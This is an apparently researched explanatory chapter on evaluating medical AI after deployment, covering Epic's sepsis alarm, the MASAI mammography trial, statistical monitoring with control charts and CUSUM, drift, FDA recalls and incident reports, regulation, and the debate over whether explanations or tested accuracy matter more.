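A correct alarm is of little use if the doctor already suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate the alarm was before doctors acted, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each patient, they noted when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen. They measured the alarm's accuracy using progressively earlier scores.

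| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The strong results in the top row include scores from after the patient had developed sepsis. In the bottom row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis (4.9%), so a hospital that picked patients at random for extra checks would have found about as many cases per patient checked.

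In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. The alarm's inputs included antibiotics, which is the weakness Lasko and colleagues describe in their example of a sepsis model. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected some of the patient data behind the score reflected what clinicians already believed, perhaps unintentionally.

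This shortcut explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because prediction is harder for any model earlier in a hospital stay, when less is known about the patient. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the alarm's AUC had fallen by the same amount, it would have been about 0.53, still barely better than guessing.

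The scoring method may also have been somewhat unfair to both models. It used each patient's highest score before the cutoff. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within 5 hours, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and so had more time to reach a high score by chance. A different method might have put the alarm slightly above 0.5, but it probably would not have made the alarm a useful early warning.

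### Epic's reply and the part secrecy played

Epic replied in 2021 that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the alarm. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid-response team that wanted to check many patients, but that doctors and nurses on a ward would need a higher one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms without changing the AUC, but the alarm would miss even more sepsis cases than the 67% it already missed.

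After the 2024 study, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had published evidence of the alarm's positive effect on patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). This reply is more substantial, because an inaccurate alarm could still help if it prompted nurses to check patients they would otherwise have left alone, and the Michigan studies did not measure patients' outcomes with and without it. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the alarm was in use.

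About three years passed between the alarm's release and its first independent test. The alarm was a logistic regression, one of the readable kinds of model that the pneumonia researchers had preferred in the 1990s, so complexity did not cause the delay.

Secrecy had more to do with the delay. Wong and colleagues complained of an "underbelly" of confidential documents, unreviewed by outside experts, on the performance of commercial models. Epic denied that the model was secret and said that its customers' administrators could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures. Both statements can be true, because a hospital that had bought the alarm could look up how it worked, but a researcher elsewhere could not check the claimed AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

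Secrecy cannot explain the whole delay, because Michigan's researchers only had to compare the alarm's scores with their own patients' diagnoses. Any of the 170 customers with enough patients and a data analyst could have done the same. But if they believed the company's figures, most hospitals had little reason to check.

An explanation would have been more likely to shorten the delay here than with CAD. A doctor who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs might have asked whether the alarm was responding to decisions doctors had already made, much as doctors questioned the asthma rule. But if Epic's account is right, administrators could already see that list. They also could not have learned from it how much accuracy the alarm lost without the doctors' orders. Measuring that required comparing the times of the scores with the times of the orders.

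### The revised alarm

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how this version replaced the logistic regression with a large collection of decision trees and was trained to predict sepsis defined by international criteria instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients' data.

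An editorial published with the 2021 study warned that more complex models might create "insurmountable barriers" to testing by hospitals. The new version is harder to interpret than the old one, but hospitals have been able to test it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To make the results comparable, they set the alarm threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

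| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, when the alarm was right | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The second row matters most because the original version had failed this test at Michigan. The revised version lost very little accuracy when the researchers excluded scores from after the doctors acted. It also did better than the original at all four health systems. But the same threshold would not work everywhere, because the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

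These results probably overstate the new version's performance somewhat. Its definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would not count as a missed case. The alarm was also live during the study, so a doctor who responded to a false alarm by ordering a culture and antibiotics could help turn it into a recorded case of sepsis. The researchers found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed since the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. At Michigan, they also had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases because the model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

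Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem of a live alarm by testing the new version while staff could not see its scores. The study covered 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 by the usual method, which uses each patient's highest score. When the team instead checked at every hour of the stay whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

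A doctor on a ward has to respond to each alert as it comes, so the lower figure is closer to everyday experience. However, the hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients. At the four systems that had, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 using a similar hour-by-hour approach and a 12-hour limit.

The four-system study came more than three years after the revised version was released, about the same delay as for the original. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one. The study was not designed to test whether the new alarm saves lives.

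### Counting the cancers that screening missed

Newer AI for mammograms has had a more demanding test. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The program scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious findings (Lund University, *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*). CAD had also marked suspicious findings, so marking alone cannot explain why the newer program did better.

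The final results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The table also includes earlier figures from the trial, summarized in the expert paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

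| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than screening by two radiologists. The 12% reduction in interval cancers was a difference of about 11 women between groups of roughly 53,000 each, and it was not statistically significant. The improvement in sensitivity was significant, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings.

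Sensitivity needs some care here, because researchers can count only the cancers that eventually come to light:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Finding more cancers at screening raises this figure even if some of them would never have caused illness and the number of interval cancers stays the same, so interval cancers are the stricter measure. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European experts take as a sign of real benefit. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

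The MASAI researchers did not need to know how the program reached its scores. They assigned women at random, which avoided the main weakness of the CAD studies, where clinics and radiologists chose whether to use CAD. The average could still hide a fault confined to a small group of women, but epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities.

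Such trials are slow, since researchers must wait two years after screening to count the interval cancers, and the software changes in the meantime. MASAI used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version). In MASAI, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, so a clinic that installs version 2.1 would use a screening procedure that the trial did not test.

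## How hospitals and regulators find faults after installation

A trial such as MASAI tests one version of a program in one screening service. A hospital that installs a program still has to find out whether the program works on that hospital's patients. For an uncommon disease this can take years, even if staff record every mistake they hear about.

### How long a fault can go undetected

Suppose a hospital X-rays 120 patients a year who have an untreated collapsed lung. It counts them separately from patients who already have a chest drain, because a tool that recognizes drains would do much better on the treated patients. The tool's maker promises a sensitivity of 90% for untreated patients, but the real figure is 70%, so the tool misses 36 of them a year instead of 12.

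The hospital often never learns a patient's final diagnosis, so suppose it traces only one miss in five to the tool. It will then learn of an average of 7.2 misses a year, compared with 2.4 if the tool performed as its maker promised.

Counts this small vary a lot by chance. If the misses are independent, the number traced in a year roughly follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare events, where λ is the expected number:

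$$P(k \text{ traced misses}) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The hospital investigates whenever it traces six or more errors in a year. The first row of the table shows how well this rule works, and the other rows show the results when one or two assumptions change.

| Hospital and check | Expected if the promise holds | Expected with the fault | Alarm at | False alarm, per check | Fault caught, per check |
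|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 cases a year, one miss in five traced, yearly check | 2.4 | 7.2 | 6 | 4% | 72% |
| 120 cases a year, every miss traced, quarterly check | 3 | 9 | 7 | 3% | 79% |
| 12 cases a year, one miss in five traced, yearly check | 0.24 | 0.72 | 2 | 2% | 16% |
| 12 cases a year, one miss in five traced, one check after ten years | 2.4 | 7.2 | 6 | 4% | 72% |

The larger hospital will probably catch the fault at its first yearly check, but there is a 28% chance that the first check misses it and an 8% chance that the first two both do. Each year of delay, the fault causes the tool to miss a collapsed lung in about 24 more patients. The hospital with a tenth of the cases needs ten years to collect enough of them for an equally good test, and by then it will probably have replaced the software or the X-ray machine.

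Tracing every miss would let the larger hospital check every three months, although four checks a year would raise the yearly risk of a false alarm to about 13%. The hospital also needs to know what share of misses it traces. If the true share were one in ten, it would trace only 3.6 misses a year from the faulty tool, and the alarm set at six would catch the fault 16% of the time.

Small hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their counts, since ten of them together would see as many cases as the large one. The American College of Radiology launched a registry called Assess-AI to track how imaging AI performs across the US (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*). A British registry recorded where hospitals used AI but not how well it worked. Pooling is most useful for faults in the product itself. If a fault came from one hospital's scanner, good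 results from the other nine would make it harder to detect.

### Comparing the tool's answers with a diagnosis

The example assumes that someone eventually learns what was wrong with the patient. Hospitals often use the radiologist's written report in place of a confirmed diagnosis, because every film has a report and it is available within days. Software can extract the diagnoses from the reports, but this introduces the same kinds of labeling errors that affected the public X-ray collections.

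A report is also a poor check if the radiologist saw the tool's answer before writing it, because agreement may then mean only that the radiologist followed the tool. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tracked agreement over time in a simulation at two British hospital groups. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the answers of commercial chest X-ray products in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed at about 72% at one site and, by the researchers' model, rose from about 70% to a little over 80% at the other.

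Readers' agreement with the product rose at the second site, and a hospital that used agreement to measure accuracy would have recorded this as an improvement. The study had no independent diagnoses, so it could not show whether the readers were learning when to trust the product or had stopped checking it. These readers were junior doctors who fitted the sessions around their clinical work, while the first site used experienced radiographers with time set aside. Each site had four readers, and no individual reader's change was large enough to cross the statistical limits, so the difference between the sites is only a reason to investigate further.

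The hospital can avoid this problem by having a radiologist read randomly chosen films without seeing the tool's answer. A random sample also includes patients who never came back, who are missing from a count of traced misses. The drawback is the amount of reading. Suppose the invented tool passes 20,000 films a year as clear, including the 36 collapsed lungs it missed. A radiologist who reread 1,000 of them would find about two misses on average, compared with 0.6 if the maker's promise held, and one year's result could easily be consistent with either rate. To find 7.2 a year on average, the radiologist would have to reread 4,000.

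Random rereading is better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. A hospital could improve its chances of finding rare ones by sampling more heavily from higher-risk patients, such as those who arrived with sudden chest pain.

### Control charts and unusual films

A control chart plots a count over time, with limits that the count would rarely cross by chance alone. Factories use these charts to detect when a machine starts producing more defects. An alarm triggered by six misses in a year is a crude version of a control chart. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, can raise an alarm sooner because it updates a running total after every patient.

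Luis and colleagues made such charts for each finding that the two products could report. Their charts followed the products' answers, so they didn't need a diagnosis. For each film, a formula based on the patient's age and sex gave the probability *p* that the product would report the finding. If *y* is 1 when the product does report it and 0 when it doesn't, the usual form of the chart for detecting a doubling of the odds is:

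$$S_t = \max\big(0,\ S_{t-1} + y_t \log 2 - \log(1 + p_t)\big)$$

When *p* is 10%, a positive answer adds 0.60 to the total *S* and a negative one subtracts 0.10. The total stays low as long as about one film in ten is positive, but eventually crosses the limit if positive answers become more frequent. A second chart detects a halving of the odds in the same way.

Most of the charts stayed within their limits, but one product's charts crossed them for three findings and the other's for one. Some of these crossings may be due to chance, because the researchers ran two charts per finding and set each limit to give a false alarm about 5% of the time.

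The researchers also looked for unusual films. A network converted each film into a list of numbers, and a statistical test flagged 78 of 898 films whose numbers were far from the average. Most of the flagged films were unusual for a visible reason, such as poor positioning, an implant or an image artifact. The researchers had set the threshold so that slightly under a tenth of the films would exceed it in any case, so the count of 78 is little evidence of image quality at the hospital. A sudden rise in the share of flagged films would be more informative, because it could mean that a new machine or procedure had changed the films.

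Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. The study showed that the platform can run inside a hospital, but it used archived films and did not test whether the alarms would have prevented harm. The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted the second site's records, so the charts and film checks cover only the first site. A hospital investigating a missed diagnosis months later would also need such records.

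### Why a fault present from the first day causes no drift

After a model is installed, changes in patients, equipment or practice, known as drift, can alter its accuracy. A hospital might buy a new scanner, start X-raying sicker patients or face an epidemic that makes one disease much more common. Monitoring for drift means comparing the model's inputs or answers with those from an earlier period.

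Comparing a tool's results with those from an earlier period will not reveal a fault that was already present then. The invented tool should find 108 of the 120 untreated collapsed lungs each year, but it finds 84 in its first year and about 84 in every later year. In the study by Luis and colleagues, the expected probability *p* came from the products' own early answers. A chart built this way would use the faulty tool's low rate as its baseline and stay flat for as long as the hospital used the tool.

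*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray tool for COVID-19 whose AUC was above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 in hospitals. Over 19 weeks of use, the AUC stayed between 0.66 and 0.74, so someone who compared each week with the one before would have thought the tool was stable. The researchers who measured the AUC knew it was poor because they had the patients' diagnoses.

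A hospital can sometimes detect a fault from the first day by comparing its films with the training data instead of with its own past films. If the developer trained the tool on outpatients and the hospital uses it in intensive care, the difference will be obvious. But the comparison can't reveal wrong labels in the training data, or a shortcut that both sets of films share. Hospitals often can't make this comparison because companies disclose little about the patients in their datasets, as Chow and colleagues point out.

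Drift can also expose an old fault. If a tool relies on a quirk of one X-ray machine, its answers may change abruptly when the hospital replaces the machine. An investigation could then find the shortcut.

### What Mayo Clinic's monitoring caught

Few hospitals have published what their monitoring found. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) give one detailed account in *State of the AI*, covering 17 algorithms that Mayo Clinic built for its own radiology departments. The algorithms process CT, MRI and PET scans, not plain X-rays. Most outline organs or measure their size, and others clean up or combine images. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week.

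Mayo Clinic began monitoring its algorithms in earnest in the spring of 2024. Software emails the technical staff when an algorithm crashes or uses too much memory. Every week, the team looks at control charts of how often each algorithm ran and checks the scans for drift, using limits based on the data it used to develop the algorithms. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm in full and asks its users for their opinions.

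The weekly counts for two algorithms fell to zero. One, which traces nerve fibers in the brain, had stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the description attached to them. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiation treatment, had stopped receiving scans after a change in the computer system. The team repaired the first and retired the second, since the doctors had an alternative. Another time, a count rose sharply because a new user had been clicking on the results of the wrong algorithm.

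A harder problem involved an algorithm that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain. It failed more and more often during 2024, and when it failed, the specialists' typical working time rose from 19 to 44 minutes. The cases seemed unrelated until the team compared them all at the yearly review and found that many came from a new type of CT scanner. The algorithm failed on very large images and very thin slices, which the new scanner often produced. The team stopped sending such scans to the algorithm and began work on a new version.

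In all these cases the algorithm had produced no output, received no scans or had an unusual number of clicks. None of the published examples is a confident wrong answer. Cook and colleagues say that finding errors of this kind requires a person, who usually has to notice the problem and submit a ticket. For three of the algorithms, the team also keeps outlines that specialists have corrected by hand, so it can measure error directly on ordinary patients. A tool that outputs a score for pneumonia doesn't produce such corrections as a by-product.

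In Mayo's counts, one algorithm, which measures body composition, accounts for about 78% of the runs. Three others run four times a week or less, so even an excellent chart would take a long time to show that one of them had become less accurate.

### What other hospitals report

Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the US, between April and June 2024. Monitoring usually meant reviewing old cases by hand and comparing the AI's results with the radiology reports. Automated or statistical checks were much less common. Most of the AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use.

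The radiologists complained most about a lack of time and staff. They also said that colleagues did not record the AI's errors consistently, because this added to their work, and that some vendors could not explain how to monitor their own product. In the invented hospital, either problem would reduce the share of misses that staff traced. The researchers had looked for radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments may well monitor their AI less.

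Conteh and colleagues write that only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI after installation in 2024, and that most of those hospitals lacked continuous drift detection. They cite *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). That article reports the 58.1% but gives no figure for drift detection.

The 58.1% figure comes from the American Hospital Association's annual survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief on the same survey, reports that among hospitals using predictive AI, 58% monitored all or most of their models and 20% monitored some or a few (79% together, because of rounding). Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that monitored none. So the 58.1% almost certainly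 refers to hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, and most of the remaining 42% either monitored fewer or didn't know.

Even the hospitals that monitored at least some models (79%) may have done very little, because their answers don't show what the monitoring involved. A hospital that only checked whether the software was running could reasonably have said yes. Only about half of the hospitals replied, usually through their chief information officer. The survey covered models connected to the electronic patient record, such as sepsis alarms, so it is weak evidence about tools that read X-rays.

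In a 2022 radiology survey by Becker and colleagues, which Chow and colleagues cite, 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the accuracy of the AI's diagnoses with the radiologists'. This result is less comforting than the similar figure of 58.1% because it counts people who were not doing the check.

### When AI reports normal films alone

All these checks become harder if no radiologist looks at the X-ray. Some developers want AI to report normal chest X-rays by itself and pass only the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines this idea for the UK, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Oxipit, a European company, has already received a CE mark for a tool of this kind, which allows it to be sold in the EU. British radiation rules still require a person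 to sign off the report, so British hospitals can't let the tool report X-rays by itself.

According to Nash and colleagues, studies report sensitivities above 99% when developers choose a threshold suited to clearing normal films. At those thresholds, the tools correctly cleared between 28% and 67% of normal films and sent the rest to a radiologist. That would still remove a great deal of work. But the 99% is an average, so sensitivity could be much lower for patients with an untreated collapsed lung.

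If an AI tool reported the films it judged normal without a radiologist, the hospital would lose its most common method of monitoring, which is to compare the tool's answers with radiologists' reports. Radiologists would also have no chance to notice something the tool had missed on those films. Any errors in these reports would be disease that the tool had called normal, the kind of error hospitals are least likely to hear about.

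Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random selection of the films that AI has classified as normal. They doubt that reports of harm would be enough, because staff seldom report problems with medical devices. Random rereading would preserve an independent check, but the more films radiologists reread, the less time AI would save. The hypothetical hospital would have to reread 4,000 of its 20,000 films to find about seven missed collapsed lungs a year.

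The change could also affect the radiologists. Regularly seeing normal films keeps them confident about what normal looks like, and trainees need normal films to learn. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see mainly abnormal films may gradually change their threshold for calling a film abnormal. If this happened, their rereadings would be a less reliable standard for judging the AI.

"Normal" has no agreed definition for X-rays. One study excluded any X-ray with long-standing changes or harmless variations in anatomy, while others are less strict. Two tools could therefore have the same reported sensitivity but behave differently on elderly patients with old scars. A correct report of a normal X-ray may also be incomplete, since a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows.

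### What recalls reveal

When a company finds a serious fault in a medical device, it may recall the product, which for software can mean a correction instead of a return. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA against the agency's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). They counted a recall once for each device it affected, so a single problem could appear several times.

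| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recalls |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 |
| Physical hazard | 14 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 |

The largest category would include a missed collapsed lung. But many AI devices are scanners or other machines that use AI in one part, and the categories don't separate model mistakes from ordinary software bugs. A model is very unlikely to have caused the biochemical hazards.

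Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues say this is about double the figure for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is similar to one already on sale. This comparison does not show whether AI devices are recalled more often. Part of the difference may arise because many AI devices are new. A device cleared in 2023 could not have had a recall in its fifth year before the study ended in November 2024.

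Among the 60 recalled devices, those with no reported clinical testing averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for the tested ones. After adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty, a lack of testing was associated with 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This supports testing before sale, although the untested devices may have differed in other ways. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead to hasty launches. Alternatively, these companies' products may be in more hospitals, where more people can discover a fault.

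The other 890 devices may also have faults. A device is recalled only after someone finds a fault, so a faulty device can avoid recall if nobody checks its results.

### What incident reports reveal

The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries. In February 2026, Reuters published a review of reports on AI devices. They included allegations that a heart monitor missed abnormal heartbeats and that an ultrasound program mislabeled parts of a fetus.

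One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The device was on the market for about three years before its manufacturer added AI in 2021, and in that time the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

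The FDA reports don't establish that the AI caused the injuries. Such reports can be incomplete and aren't meant to determine the cause of an injury. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says they show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Comparing the periods before and after 2021 also requires the number of operations in each. If surgeons used the system much more often after 2021, the number of reports would have risen without any change in safety.

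Incident reports are much more likely to reveal a fault like the one alleged in the TruDi cases than a fault in a tool that reads X-rays. A surgeon who injures an artery knows within minutes that something has gone wrong and which device was in use. If a tool wrongly marks an X-ray as clear, the patient may become ill days later, and the doctor who makes the diagnosis may not know that the first hospital used AI.

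### What the law requires after sale

The US and the EU both make manufacturers mainly responsible for monitoring their devices. The FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could do so if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths. For some higher-risk devices, the FDA can also order the manufacturer to collect safety data after sale. The reporting rules work only after someone has connected a patient's harm with the device, the step most likely to fail when an X-ray tool misses a disease.

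The EU's Medical Device Regulation goes further by requiring manufacturers to collect and analyze data on a device's performance throughout its life, even if no one has reported harm. Manufacturers still depend on hospitals for diagnoses, and Chow and colleagues found that slow approval of data sharing limited what vendors could monitor.

The EU's AI Act adds monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems, which include most medical AI. Conteh and colleagues note that the Act assigns duties to organizations that use these systems, such as hospitals, as well as to the companies that provide them. These duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review, an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

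In the US, responsibility is more scattered. The FDA reviews devices before sale and lets manufacturers agree in advance on how they may later update a model. Another federal office requires makers of electronic record systems to disclose information about prediction models. Hospitals that receive federal money may not discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, which gives them a legal reason to measure a tool's accuracy for each group. Conteh and colleagues found no single agency that follows a hospital tool from approval through years of use, and they recommend mandatory monitoring after installation.

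Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies further evidence. The original sepsis alarm was in use for about three years before its first independent test, and this rule would set a deadline for such tests. It would not require anyone to explain how the model works, but the evidence would have to include patients' later diagnoses. If manufacturers had to show only that a tool's answers had remained stable, they could renew the clearance of a tool that had been wrong from the start.

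## The arguments over when an explanation is needed

If a hospital can check a tool's answers against patients' later diagnoses, it may not need to know how the tool works. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about this, partly because they have different users in mind.

People want explanations for at least three purposes: auditing a model, deciding about a patient, and contesting a decision. An argument that works for one purpose can fail for another. With the invented X-ray tool that misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, the developer needs to find out whether the network relies on the drain. An emergency doctor needs to know whether to trust the tool's result for one breathless patient. If that patient goes home and gets worse, the patient may want to challenge the decision and will ask what part the tool played in it.

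### Whether tested accuracy is enough

In a well-known 2019 paper, the philosopher Alex London argued for judging medical AI by its accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard summarize his argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before disputing it. Medicine already relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilizes mood. The most accurate AI is often a black box, and choosing a less accurate model means more patients are misdiagnosed. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

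A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add a theory of knowledge to this argument, which they call computational reliabilism. Their premise is that people can justifiably believe the results of a process that is usually right. A doctor who uses a reliable program to calculate chemotherapy doses can therefore believe that a dose is correct without following the calculation. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the program. Developers compare its results with known answers and experimental data, check that the results don't depend on an arbitrary modeling choice, look at its past successes and failures,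 and consult experts.

They also argue that explanations can't solve the problem of opacity. A heat map comes from a second program, and anyone who believes the map needs a reason to trust that program, which may be as opaque as the first. But their own theory suggests that a reliable method of explanation can justify a belief without being transparent, as any reliable process can. Researchers can test an explanation by its predictions, as they did when they moved side markers between COVID-19 films. The argument therefore counts only against untested explanations.

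Durán and Jongsma do not claim that accuracy settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first, and a more accurate prediction would not end the disagreement.

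The main weakness of the case for accuracy is that a test can share the model's fault. A high score for "emphysema" meant little when the test labels confused a lung disease with air under the skin. London gives the same reply to the asthma case as Lasko and colleagues. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, quote him as calling the pneumonia model "actuarially correct". On this view, the mistake would lie in using the model for a decision it had never been tested for.

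This is a good reply, but it requires someone to know which decision and which patients to test. Nobody thought to test the pneumothorax network separately on untreated patients until a radiologist noticed the pattern in its errors. The radiologist didn't need an explanation of the network to notice it, so the case supports more thorough testing at least as much as it supports explanations.

A reliable program can also become unreliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a program that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. It has learned that severe cancer is common in one zip code, where there is a toxic factory, so it rates doubtful scans from there as serious. When the factory closes, the extra risk disappears, but the program still rates those scans as serious, and surgeons remove tumors that would never have caused harm.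 The error is hard to notice because nobody can observe whether a removed tumor would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomized trial could reveal the overtreatment. An explanation that mentioned the zip code could at least have given someone a reason to ask about the factory.

They also point out that Durán and Jongsma appear to contradict themselves by saying that reliabilism does not require transparency, then later in the same paper calling transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. *Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) again presents reliabilism as an alternative that does not require opening the algorithm, but does not explain the earlier sentence. Durán and Jongsma do say that their list of evidence is open to additions, such as a measure of the uncertainty in each of the program's answers.

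The comparison with aspirin has limits too. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin always works the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. This matters less for a product its maker has frozen, but even a frozen X-ray tool can become less accurate when a hospital changes its scanner. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), compare medical AI with drugs that doctors trust because regulators have approved them. They acknowledge that most AI devices in the US reached the market without a clinical trial, so doctors usually have much weaker evidence for the AI than for the drug. Babic and colleagues want regulators to demand more trials, especially for higher-risk devices.

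### Tasks that nobody has fully specified

The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim explained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) why testing may not be enough. A test can check only the goals someone has specified, and for many tasks nobody can specify everything that matters. There are too many possible situations to list, or the measurable goal is only a substitute for the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people then need an explanation to help them notice what the specification left out.

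Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish an incomplete specification from ordinary uncertainty. A small test set makes a model's accuracy uncertain, but a statistician can calculate that uncertainty without knowing how the model works. They also accept that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in real use. Their examples include aircraft collision-avoidance software.

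This account fits the medical cases well. Developers chose "pneumothorax" as the target to predict, when hospitals most wanted to find untreated cases. In another case they chose death after hospital care, when doctors wanted to know who could safely stay at home.

But an explanation reveals the missing part only if someone looks at it and recognizes that something is wrong. In the experiments with planted faults, heat maps of ordinary films did not reveal a hospital tag to an auditor who did not already know about it. A trial that measures outcomes patients care about can sometimes detect a fault that an explanation would not. In the MASAI trial, a fault that caused many more missed cancers should have raised the count of interval cancers, even if no one had anticipated the fault.

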